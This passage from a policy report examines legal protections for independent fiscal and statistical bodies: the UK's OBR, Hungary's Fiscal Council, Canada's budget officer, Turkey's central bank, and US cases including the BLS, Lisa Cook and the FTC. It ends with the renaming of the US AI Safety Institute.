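The OBR did worse than the Treasury in the first comparison of their forecasts. Conway, in *OBR*, pointed out that the OBR's year-ahead growth forecast from June 2010 had missed by 1.4 percentage points, while the Treasury's had missed by an average of 1.3 points since 1990. This compares one forecast with twenty years of them, so it is very weak evidence about the accuracy of either forecaster.

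The pandemic dominates any longer comparison, because two years of such large errors can outweigh a decade of ordinary ones, whether or not overestimates and underestimates are allowed to cancel. In March 2020 the OBR underestimated government borrowing for the next financial year by £258.0 billion and overestimated it for the year after that by £108.6 billion, according to its later evaluation. The average error over the two years was £183 billion, ignoring direction. If the errors are allowed to cancel, the OBR was too optimistic by an average of about £75 billion a year.

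Accounts of the OBR's forecasting record differ, most likely because the favourable ones leave out the pandemic years or adjust for them. In a 2023 review of its forecasts, the OBR acknowledged that because of the pandemic its average errors were larger than the Treasury's had been at every forecast horizon. Yet Richard Hughes, who succeeded Chote as chair, told MPs in February 2026 that the same review had found the OBR more accurate and less biased than the Treasury for the first three years of a forecast, and worse in years four and five. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury* (2024), the government said that the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hughes argued that adjusting for the pandemic is fair because growth was between 2.5% and 2.75% almost every year when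 he worked at the Treasury in the 2000s, so forecasting it took little skill.

That defence is reasonable, but it also weakens the comparison. If the Treasury had an easier decade than the OBR, nobody knows how the Treasury would have done after 2010.

Over the medium term, the OBR has expected too much growth and too little borrowing. For years it assumed that productivity growth would return to something like its rate before the financial crisis, and it repeatedly had to revise that assumption down. Most other forecasters made the same mistake, and there is no sign that ministers asked for it. Independence protects a forecaster from government pressure, but it does not correct errors that most forecasters share.

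Hughes said that in recent years departments' spending had accounted for all of the error in borrowing forecasts for years four and five, because errors in other items had cancelled out. Governments set tight provisional budgets for the years after their current spending plans end, then loosen them when those years arrive. The OBR had to base its forecast on stated policy, so these optimistic plans went into the official figures. Chote called the resulting error "a feature and not a bug", because Parliament had asked for a forecast of current policy, not a guess at what ministers would do next.

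So the protections removed ministers' influence over the assumptions the OBR chose itself, but not over those ministers supplied. In the past few years the OBR has gained a legal right to replace departments' spending plans with its own, more realistic figures. Hughes expects this to improve the forecasts for later years. Chote is wary of the idea, since a forecaster who predicts that a Chancellor will break her promises enters "a very politicised space". Both are probably right, so the OBR has to weigh more accurate forecasts against greater political exposure.

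Chote also described a subtler kind of influence. Before each budget the Treasury meets the OBR to present papers on how new policies might help the economy. He could not recall the Treasury admitting in any of these papers, during his ten years as chair, that an earlier policy was working less well than it had hoped. This can tilt a forecast upwards without anyone lying. Under Hughes the OBR counted 19 policies with some measurable effect on the economy's capacity, mostly tiny, and then decided to count only those worth at least 0.1% of GDP by the fifth year, which left six.

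The OBR's forecast errors are still large. *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the OBR had underestimated borrowing by around £60 billion across successive forecasts. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report 2026* (2026) covers forecasts for 2024–25 and attributes much of the error to unexpected shocks, above all the jump in energy prices in 2022.

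### A budget without a forecast

In September 2022 the UK government avoided an unwelcome forecast without interfering with the OBR. Liz Truss became Prime Minister on 6 September. Two days later her Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, dismissed Sir Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior civil servant. On 23 September Kwarteng announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of a very expensive scheme to hold down energy bills. He published no OBR forecast with them, although the OBR had already given him a draft and offered to update it.

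The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the interest rate on long-term government debt rose so fast that the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to keep some pension funds from collapsing. Within a month Truss had dismissed Kwarteng, his successor had reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss had announced her resignation. The OBR then wrote its forecast in such a hurry that it came to only 60 pages.

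It is hard to say how much of this was due to the missing forecast. Interest rates were rising around the world, the pension funds had taken risks that few people knew about, and lenders might have balked at the tax cuts even with a forecast. But a government that declines an available forecast gives lenders a reason to assume that the forecast would have been bad.

Fixed terms and the need for MPs' consent to dismissal protected the OBR's chair that autumn. Kwarteng could dismiss Scholar within days, but removing Hughes would have required a listed reason and the committee's agreement, and Hughes stayed. The OBR's right to publish did not secure a forecast, and the government did not have to break the law to go without one. The 2011 Act required the OBR to produce two forecasts a year but did not require a Chancellor to wait for one, and the Charter let the Treasury decide when a forecast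 should accompany an announcement.

In 2024 a Labour government passed the Budget Responsibility Act, known as the fiscal lock, which requires an OBR assessment of tax or spending measures worth at least 1% of GDP. The Act would have applied to Kwarteng's 2022 tax cuts, which came to nearly 2% of GDP, but it would not have stopped him. A Chancellor can still announce a package that the OBR considers ruinous, as long as the OBR has a chance to assess it. Lenders and MPs would then have to stop it, as they did in 2022.

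### The leak, the resignation and the empty chair

On the morning of 26 November 2025, a technical mistake by the OBR let outsiders open its budget report on its website before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had presented her budget to the Commons. The OBR's non-executive directors investigated within days, but had no time to check properly whether the same thing had happened before earlier budgets, and recommended an urgent forensic examination. James Murray, a Treasury minister, promised one in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025). The National Cyber Security Centre carried out a second inquiry, and the OBR published both.

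Hughes resigned on 1 December, five days after the leak. He later told MPs that the leak was "a technical but serious error" for which he took full personal responsibility. His public account does not suggest that ministers pushed him to resign. The four protections were of little use because they guard against governments, and the OBR had caused this damage itself.

The OBR lost some independence in practice, although the law had not changed. *Headline news* (2026) announced that the March 2026 forecast would appear on the Treasury's website once the Chancellor had finished speaking, because the OBR had not yet made its own arrangements secure. Dame Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, stressed that the Treasury would publish the forecast "without any interference", and there is no reason to doubt it. But the OBR once again needed the Treasury to release its work, sixteen years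 after the row over Budd's job figures.

Filling the vacancy took much longer. The Treasury did not advertise the post until 20 February 2026, almost three months after Hughes resigned. In June, when the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, appeared before the Treasury Committee (2026), the Labour MP John Grady pointed out that the Treasury must give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a budget. Notice of a budget on 28 October would be due in mid-August.

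In the meantime the two remaining members of the Budget Responsibility Committee, Tom Josephs and David Miles, ran the OBR together. The OBR made Josephs its interim accounting officer, responsible for how it spent public money. The two produced the March forecast and the annual evaluation on time. A body with one strong leader and no deputies would have had more difficulty that winter, so a committee of several members gives some protection against a Chancellor who delays filling a post, deliberately or not.

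The Treasury Committee consented to Professor Jonathan Haskel's appointment as chair in July and published *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) on the 16th. The MPs had moved quickly, but they warned that after a similar delay a future committee would be entitled to ignore a Treasury request for speed. The threat is not very strong, because delaying a good candidate to punish the Treasury would also prolong the vacancy.

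Ten years earlier, after Chote's late reappointment, the same committee had asked Chancellors to nominate people at least four and a half months before a post fell vacant. This was only a recommendation, and it would not have covered a sudden resignation. The committee can veto an appointment only once a Chancellor has proposed somebody. A deadline in the Act, with some consequence for missing it, would have dealt with both late reappointments and sudden resignations.

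### The critics and the committee's reply

The OBR had many critics by the time Hughes left. Truss has called for its abolition. Others want to reform it, and the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry on 12 December 2025 to hear their views.

Some critics object to the power of unelected people. Lydia Prieg of the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, told the Treasury Committee in March 2026 that every figure in the OBR's model involves a value judgement, because economists disagree about most of them. Choosing a figure from the middle of the published range is also a judgement, and it delays the effect of new ideas on the forecasts. A Chancellor whose plan depends on one of those ideas then faces something like a veto. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from that hearing also includes testimony from Ben Clift, a political economist at Warwick University who has written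 a book on the OBR. He thought that one person often made the most important judgements about the economy, and that these depended more on training and gut feeling than the OBR's technical manner suggested. He added that all the members in fifteen years had been white men.

The OBR's defenders answer that it cannot veto anything. Chote told MPs that only one of the world's roughly 55 fiscal councils can hold up a budget, and that the OBR is in the minority that do not even recommend policies. A Chancellor may reject its forecast, explain why and carry on. This is accurate as a description of the law, but it has been less convincing as a description of practice since 2022, because a Chancellor who rejected the forecast now would remind lenders of Kwarteng. The OBR has a fair amount of power in practice despite having none formally, and it gained most of that power because a government tried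 to do without it. Argentina's central bank, by contrast, had strong legal independence but little in practice.

Prieg would hand the official forecast back to the government and have a larger OBR check it, perhaps with nine members who could disagree in public, as members of Germany's Council of Economic Experts may. Most countries do something like this. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from May contains some support for the idea. In it, Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch forecasting bureau, explained that the Dutch government has to use the bureau's economic forecast but makes its own budget projection. Her bureau was therefore not responsible for the figure that everyone argued about, and she thought this had put her in an easier position than the OBR's chair.

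Chote objects that councils that only check a government's forecast tend to have to fight for information, while the OBR works on the figures with officials as the budget takes shape. In his time there, it drew on the equivalent of 125 full-time staff in other departments and had only about six economists working on its forecast of the wider economy. Those officials would have less reason to help a body whose job was to find fault with their department's forecast. Ruth Curtice of the Resolution Foundation, another think tank, suggested a smaller change, increasing the number of OBR members from three to five and overlapping their terms. This would spread the judgement among more people and make a long vacancy less damaging, and it has few obvious drawbacks.

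The strongest complaint is about a figure the OBR publishes, which newspapers call headroom. Under the current rules, the government's day-to-day spending must be no higher than its income in 2029–30, and headroom is the margin by which the OBR expects the government to manage this. Chancellors have tended to leave very little headroom, so a small change in the forecast can mean a tax rise.

Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, pointed out that small errors can change the borrowing forecast substantially. If the government raises and spends about £1.5 trillion, errors of 1% in opposite directions on revenue and spending change forecast borrowing by £30 billion. He compared the OBR to a video referee who disallows a goal because the striker's toenail was offside. In the same month, Curtice noted that the OBR bases its forecast of debt interest on ten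 working days of market rates, and that by 17 March those rates had moved enough to wipe out all the good news in a forecast published two weeks earlier.

Most of that is the fault of the rules and the Chancellors who wrote them. Parliament requires the OBR to report the margin. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) identified another flaw in the rules, which let a government meet the target for falling debt by promising future action that it never takes. Van Geest had also led the latest outside review of the OBR, and people told her privately that they thought the OBR impartial, even as the press blamed it for leaving the Chancellor no room. She was not surprised, saying that "if you do not like the facts", it can be attractive to blame someone else.

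The last complaint is that the forecasts look only five years ahead. A new railway or a better school costs money within five years but may take twenty to pay for itself, so a five-year forecast records most of the cost and little of the benefit. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of America's Congressional Budget Office, favoured ten-year forecasts, which that office already produces. It switched from five years to ten when politicians set out to balance the budget in seven and needed a forecast that reached that far. Chote recalled that one Chancellor had considered the same change and dropped it. A ten-year forecast needs ten years of stated policy on taxes and benefits, and he suspected that governments were reluctant to commit themselves.

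The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (September 2026) rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence, and attributes many calls for reform to politicians who want more money to spend. Hillier blamed the "razor-thin margins" on Chancellors, not on overreach by the OBR. The committee accepted the argument about horizons and recommended a ten-year forecast, with no bearing on the fiscal rules, alongside the five-year one. It also asked the government to find time for a debate on the OBR's fifty-year projections. Ministers' responses to those projections have shrunk from more than 100 pages to 10 or 20.

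This deals well with the charge that the OBR has seized power, but less well with the worry about how it uses its judgement, because a second forecast by the same three people will contain the same assumptions. The new forecast might even give Chancellors another number to aim at. The Treasury Committee's role has grown over the period, because its staff read the emails before its 2016 report, and its members pressed the Treasury over the vacancy in 2026 and can veto the choice of who leads the OBR. The statute would constrain a government less if it had a large majority and the committee were docile.

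Haskel presented his first forecast on 28 October 2026, after energy prices had again risen sharply. The OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) projected that the government was on course to meet its main target, but the margin had shrunk and was small compared with the risks.

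## Conflicts between governments and independent bodies in Hungary, Canada, Turkey and the United States

In sixteen years the OBR has quarrelled with ministers over wording and gone months without a chair, but no Chancellor has cut off its funding, closed its office or dismissed one of its members. Governments elsewhere have taken steps like these, and every body they targeted had a statutory basis.

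### Hungary's first Fiscal Council

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in late 2008, weeks after the country took an emergency loan from the IMF, the European Union and the World Bank. The law gave the council an office of economists to forecast the public finances and estimate the cost of bills. Parliament elected the council's three members to single nine-year terms, so none of them had to please a government to keep the job. This gave them stronger formal protection than the OBR's leaders have. George Kopits, the first chair, had spent much of his career at the IMF and written widely on fiscal rules.

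Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010. That autumn his government drew up a budget that relied on special taxes on banks, energy companies and large retailers, and on pension contributions diverted from private funds to the state. The Fiscal Council criticised the budget as opaque and doubted that the plans were sustainable. Within weeks the government's majority cut the council's 2011 funding to a token amount, too little to pay its staff.

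Before the end of December the majority also amended the law to end the members' terms, close their office and set up a new council with the same name. It consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair chosen by the president of the republic. The first chair had been finance minister in Orbán's first government, and the head of the audit office had been a Fidesz MP until that year.

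The nine-year terms gave little protection. Parliament had elected Kopits and could abolish his post, so it needed no grounds to dismiss him. Repeal came less than two months after the council criticized the budget, although defenders of delegation count on repeal being slow. The council's funding was even easier to remove, because parliament voted on it every year with the rest of the budget.

Hungary's new constitution, in force since 2012, gave the reshaped council a veto over any budget that would break the national debt rule, which is far more formal power than the OBR has. But the members no longer had their own economists to produce a rival forecast, and two of the three had demanding jobs elsewhere. Still, the council did not veto a budget in its first ten years with this power.

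It is hard to establish whether this harmed Hungary. Moody's, a credit rating agency, cut the country's debt to junk status in November 2011. By then the government had also taken over most private pension savings, and the eurozone was in crisis, so lenders had other reasons to worry.

### Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

In 2006, Canada's Conservatives created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer to give MPs and senators independent analysis of the country's finances. The law that created it was meant to make government more accountable, but it gave the officer little legal protection. The officer worked inside the Library of Parliament, which controlled the officer's budget, and held office for up to five years "during pleasure", meaning the cabinet could end the appointment without giving a reason.

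Kevin Page, Canada's first Parliamentary Budget Officer, started in March 2008. In October, five days before a general election, he published an estimate that Canada's military mission in Afghanistan could cost up to C$18.1 billion by 2011. In November the finance minister forecast small surpluses and Page forecast deficits. The actual deficit for 2009–10 was about C$56 billion, so both forecasts were much too optimistic, though Page was right to expect a deficit.

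Page had expected a budget of about C$2.8 million for 2009–10, but the Library held it at C$1.8 million. The Speakers of the two houses had already complained that he was exceeding his mandate, in particular by publishing his reports directly online. The pressure therefore came at least partly from officials of Parliament, which Page was supposed to serve, and moving a watchdog's budget from the finance ministry to the legislature would not have helped him. Legislatures also have hierarchies and habits of confidentiality, and an officer who publishes reports before briefing the Speakers goes against both.

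Page had no legal protection for his funding, but Harper's Conservatives did not have a majority in the Commons and the opposition parties liked his work. In June 2009, a joint committee of MPs and senators recommended that he get the full C$2.8 million, on conditions that included keeping an estimate confidential until the member who had asked for it released it. He received the money. Page stayed until his term ended in 2013, and spent much of his last year in a dispute with departments that would not show him the details of their spending cuts.

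In 2017 Canada's Liberal government rewrote the law to make the budget officer an officer of Parliament with a separate office, a seven-year term and a legal right to government information. Both houses must approve the appointment, and the cabinet can dismiss the officer only for cause and at the request of both houses. The first draft would have required the Speakers to approve the officer's yearly work plan, but ministers dropped this requirement after the sitting officer objected.

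Canada's stronger law, like Britain's, does not ensure that a successor is in place when a term ends. Yves Giroux's seven-year term as Parliamentary Budget Officer ended in September 2025 with no successor. The cabinet can fill the post for up to six months without a vote in either house, and it appointed Jason Jacques, a senior official in the same office. An interim officer who hopes for the permanent job has reason to avoid offending the government, but Jacques told MPs that month that the government's finances were on an unsustainable path. He forecast a deficit of C$68.5 billion for 2025–26, and the government's own budget in November put it at C$78.3 billion. His interim term could run only until early March 2026, but the law sets no penalty if the government has not filled the post by then.

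### Turkey's central bank governors

Turkey's parliament rewrote its central bank law in 2001, during a banking crisis and under an IMF programme. The new law made price stability the bank's main goal, let the bank choose how to pursue it and gave the governor a five-year term. The government could dismiss a governor only on narrow grounds, such as the governor taking another job.

When Turkey moved to a presidential system in July 2018, accompanying decrees gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan sole power to appoint the central bank's governor, removed the governor's five-year term from the law and let the president end senior appointments early. A year later Erdoğan dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the bank's main interest rate at 24%. Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, said he had asked for cuts and Çetinkaya had not done what was necessary.

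| Governor | In office | How it ended | Interest rate at the end | Yearly inflation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 – July 2019 | Dismissed | 24% | 15.7% |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 – November 2020 | Dismissed | 10.25% | 11.9% |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 – March 2021 | Dismissed | 19% | 15.6% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 – June 2023 | Replaced | 8.5% | 39.6% |
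| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 – February 2024 | Resigned | 45% | 64.9% |

Ağbal lost his job two days after raising the rate to 19%, and the lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened. Kavcıoğlu began cutting in September 2021, although inflation was already close to 20%. Inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022, when the main rate was 10.5%. Savings that earned that rate for a year while prices rose at that speed would have lost about 40% of their value. Energy prices pushed up inflation almost everywhere that year, but it peaked at 10.6% in the eurozone, so most of Turkey's inflation had domestic causes.

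The four governors after Çetinkaya averaged about 14 months in office, close to the 13 months that Cukierman and colleagues found in Argentina. Cukierman and colleagues also warned that low turnover does not always mean a central bank is independent, because a governor who obeys the government may stay in office longer. Kavcıoğlu lasted the longest of the four because he did what the president wanted, and he had the worst record on inflation.

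After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan changed his policy and let Erkan raise the interest rate from 8.5% to 45% in eight months. Her successor, Fatih Karahan, raised it to 50%. Inflation fell from about 75% in May 2024 to about 31% at the end of 2025. The rules protecting governors from dismissal were no stronger when these increases began than when Ağbal was raising rates. In June 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled parts of the 2018 changes, ruling that such matters required an act of parliament, but delayed the effect by a year. The ruling came too late to help Çetinkaya, who had been dismissed nearly five years earlier.

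Erdoğan also replaced the head of the national statistics office in January 2022, weeks after it reported the highest inflation in almost twenty years.

### The US labour statistics commissioner

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the country's monthly jobs and inflation figures. Under a law dating from the 1880s, available on the government website GovInfo, the president appoints the bureau's commissioner with the Senate's approval for four years "unless sooner removed". The law sets no grounds or procedure for removal.

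Erika McEntarfer, an economist who had worked at the Census Bureau and the Treasury, became head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in January 2024 after the Senate confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 (Fortune, 2025). On 1 August 2025 the bureau announced that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to NTD's *Trump Names Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Bureau of Labor Statistics*. The bureau routinely revises its figures because many employers answer its survey late, but these revisions were unusually large. President Trump dismissed McEntarfer the same day and accused her of manipulating the numbers.

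Trump gave no evidence, and the commissioner would have difficulty fabricating the data because career staff compile the figures and she sees them only when they are nearly ready to publish. William Beach, her predecessor and a Trump appointee, made the same point publicly. Brett Matsumoto, Trump's choice to replace her, told senators in June 2026 that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data, the Miami Herald reported.

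Her four-year term did not protect her from removal, since it only set the latest date on which she had to leave. The White House removed the director of the US AI centre just as easily in 2026.

The bureau had no confirmed head for just over a year. Trump's first nominee was E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Newsday reported that critics sharply questioned his qualifications and that the White House withdrew his nomination in September 2025. Mutikani, a Reuters reporter, wrote that the Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. He took over on 11 August, according to his official biography, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*. Matsumoto had worked at the bureau since 2015 and, like the commissioner Trump had dismissed, was a career economist.

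The statistics seem to have remained reliable. In September 2025, under an acting head, the bureau announced that its yearly check against tax records pointed to 911,000 fewer new jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had first reported. Staff who feared for their jobs would have been reluctant to publish that, although the risk was smaller than it looks because most of those months fell under President Biden.

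Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, told Bloomberg Tax in *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose any tampering. She thought lost trust and withheld resources might do more damage in the long run, and that Matsumoto would inherit a bureau "knee-capped" by cuts. Suspicion alone makes readers discount honest figures, as in the example of the finance ministry's risk score.

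### Lisa Cook, Jerome Powell and the Federal Reserve

Three and a half weeks after dismissing McEntarfer, Trump tried to dismiss the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The laws on their removal have nearly the same wording, and the main difference between the two women's legal positions was that Cook's law adds "for cause."

Trump's stated reason for firing Cook was mortgage fraud. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of claiming two homes at once as her main residence in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. Cook denied the accusation and sued. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

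A district court ordered that Cook stay in office during the case, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to lift that order. The president had not told her what the evidence was or given her a way and a deadline to answer it. In the majority's view, a social media post telling her to resign did not count as notice of a charge.

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a better procedure. In August the White House told Cook that he was considering firing her (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*). A presidential memorandum of 7 October set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the case, according to a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ κλιμακώνει τις προσπάθειες για να διώξει από τη Fed*). All three members hold posts under the president, and one is Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser.

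Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, objected that Hassett's public comments showed he had prejudged the matter. Cook would also have to hand over her documents immediately but would see the White House's only a week before the hearing (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). In November she refused to attend, although the committee had already reserved the right to hold her absence against her (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing, first planned for early November, moved to 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*).

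Trump had been demanding lower interest rates for months when, in July 2025, he toured the Fed's building works with its chair, Jerome Powell, and disputed their cost on camera. In January 2026 Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened him with criminal charges over what he had told senators about the building. He called this a pretext for punishing the Fed because it did not set rates to suit the president. Rules that limit dismissal don't protect officials from prosecution, and Powell's best protection that month was political. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that handles Fed appointments, said he would oppose any nominee to the board until the matter was settled.

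Trump never dismissed Powell, whose four-year term as chair ended in May 2026. Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh, a former governor, to succeed him, and by October Warsh was chairman. When Warsh was asked whether the Fed would be involved in Cook's hearing, he answered "not to my knowledge". Trump had also used a vacancy to put Stephen Miran, his chief White House economist, on the board in September 2025. These appointments were lawful. The Federal Reserve Act slows a president down by making him wait for seats to open, but it was never meant to stop him from choosing who fills them.

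### What the Supreme Court left of for-cause removal

The Court decided Cook's case on the same day as one about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, including Rebecca Slaughter, without citing any of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

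In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the legal limits on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it because he answers to voters for their actions. It classified the FTC's work of making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case Congress had relied on for ninety years when creating independent commissions.

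The majority also questioned whether such bodies had ever been independent. In its view, officials whom a president cannot fire often become more obedient to Congress, which writes their laws and approves their funding. Page's trouble with the Speakers gives this argument some support, but it applies better to commissions that depend on yearly appropriations than to the Fed, which has its own income.

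In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court kept the restriction for the Fed, reasoning that the country's first national banks were also free of presidential control. The majority rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's reasons. It set "a substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The test is whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or is only a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, the majority warned, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors who knew this would vote with it in mind. The Court treated this self-censorship as a reason for having the rule.

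The majority did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether a false statement on a mortgage form would be sufficient cause for dismissal. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), the ruling is narrow enough that a president could fire a governor by establishing legal cause more carefully. Courts would then review that dismissal too.

Few protections against presidential removal remain outside the Fed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that members of dozens of commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure, though the Court ruled only on the FTC. The Court did not decide the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head. The majority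 also mentioned, without ruling on them, powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress in making laws. A body that tests and reports but never enforces might fit that description, but the example came from an older case, and relying on it for an office inside a government department would be risky.

Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an official, or require a quorum or supermajority before a commission acts. It can also take powers back, but Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto that.

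The Fed's exception is not very secure either. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The three dissenters in the FTC case asked why monetary policy alone should escape the rule, and Justice Barrett, who was on the other side in that case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes Cook's case as the only exception so far. It suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era before it grants another, which would be hard to find for an institution invented after 1800.

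### Which protections held

| Case | Protection in law | What happened to it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010–11 | Statute; nine-year single terms | Parliament cut the money, then rewrote the law | A new council without staff |
| Canada, 2008–09 | Statute; no security of tenure or budget | The Library withheld a third of the expected budget | A committee recommended the full sum, and Page stayed |
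| Canada, 2025–26 | Seven-year term; removal only for cause, at the request of both houses | It held, but the term ended with no successor | An interim officer, who stayed blunt |
| Turkey, 2018–24 | Five-year term; narrow grounds for dismissal | Decrees removed both | Three dismissals; inflation of 85.5% |
| US labour statistics, 2025 | Four-year term; no limit on removal | It gave no protection | A year without a confirmed head |
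| US Federal Trade Commission, 2025–26 | Seven-year term; removal for listed reasons | The Supreme Court struck it down | Commissioners serve at the president's pleasure |
| US Federal Reserve, Lisa Cook, 2025–26 | Fourteen-year term; removal for cause | Courts have enforced it so far | She stays in office while the case continues |

The table suggests that legal protection fails more often than it works, but the table covers only cases where a conflict broke out, which makes them a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

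A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 governments that would each like to silence a watchdog, half face a strong law and half a weak one. The strong law deters 40 of its 50, and the 10 that go ahead are the most determined, so 7 succeed. The weak law deters only 10 of its 50, and 28 of the other 40 succeed. Four times as many watchdogs lose under the weak law, but someone who studied only the conflicts would find that governments won 70% of them under both laws and conclude that the law made no difference.

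Years without conflict under good statutes would not prove much either, since some watchdogs stay quiet out of caution. Comparing the details of similar conflicts is more useful than counting them.

### Law or political support

One view is that powerful allies, rather than laws, protect independent bodies, and that a body that loses its allies loses its statutory protection too. Hungary fits this view well, and Turkey fits it even better, since interest rates rose to 50% once the president allowed it, without any new protection for the governor. In Canada, Page had almost no legal protection and recovered his budget because the opposition had the votes. The Supreme Court's Cook ruling recounts an older example. In 1832 Congress voted to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, an independent forerunner of the Fed, but President Jackson vetoed the bill and easily won re-election.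 Congress took almost 80 years, and several financial panics, to try again. Posen's statistics on financial interests and inflation also support this view.

The other view is that a law makes interference harder even if it cannot rule it out. The best evidence is from August 2025, when the same president tried to remove two economists within a month. McEntarfer lost her job the same day. Fifteen months later, Cook was still a governor and had voted on interest rates throughout, while the White House had been through three courts and was organising a hearing. Because the president was the same, a difference in character or wish to interfere cannot explain the different outcomes.

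The comparison is imperfect because investors all over the world hold American debt and care who sets interest rates, while few of them could have named the labour statistics commissioner. Slaughter lost despite having more detailed legal protection than Cook, so the words "for cause" were plainly not enough by themselves. Cook also needed judges who were willing to treat the Fed as special, and two of them may have been willing partly because of how markets would have reacted otherwise. But without the words "for cause", the president would have been free to dismiss her and she would have had no case. Political support for the Fed in August 2025 could not have restored her.

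Legal protection seems to matter most when those who want to interfere cannot easily change the law. Orbán had a two-thirds majority in parliament, and Erdoğan could use decrees. Trump had neither option, because amending the Federal Reserve Act would almost certainly need 60 votes in the Senate, which his party did not have. A statute protects well against a minister or president acting alone, but much less well against a government that controls the legislature, as British governments normally do.

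Even in Hungary, repeal was public, and Hungarians could see their government abolish a council that had just criticised its budget. The sceptics are right that whether voters or lenders then act is a political question.

Making it harder for a government to interfere with an independent body does not fully protect the body's members. Cook has kept her vote, but she has also faced a public accusation of mortgage fraud, more than a year of litigation and a hearing before the president's own advisers. Economists who might accept a seat on the board have presumably noticed, and some may fear similar accusations.

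## What has happened to AI assessors that have no statute

Governments have changed AI assessors more easily than fiscal councils or central banks. Orbán needed votes in parliament to get rid of Hungary's Fiscal Council, and Trump has spent more than a year in court over one Federal Reserve governor. Neither the UK AISI nor the US centre has a founding law to repeal or a for-cause removal clause to enforce in court, so ministers and presidents have renamed them, moved them and changed their leaders by announcement. Events at the US centre are harder to verify than the conflicts in Canada or Turkey, because journalists learned of several important ones from anonymous sources.

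### Names and departments

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Trump revoked the order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, but the institute continued. It was a team inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, whose officials could keep it running without the order.

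In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This reason is puzzling because the institute worked through voluntary agreements and could not limit anyone. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its main role was more or less unchanged. Lutnick's department did put more emphasis on foreign models, including a search for backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

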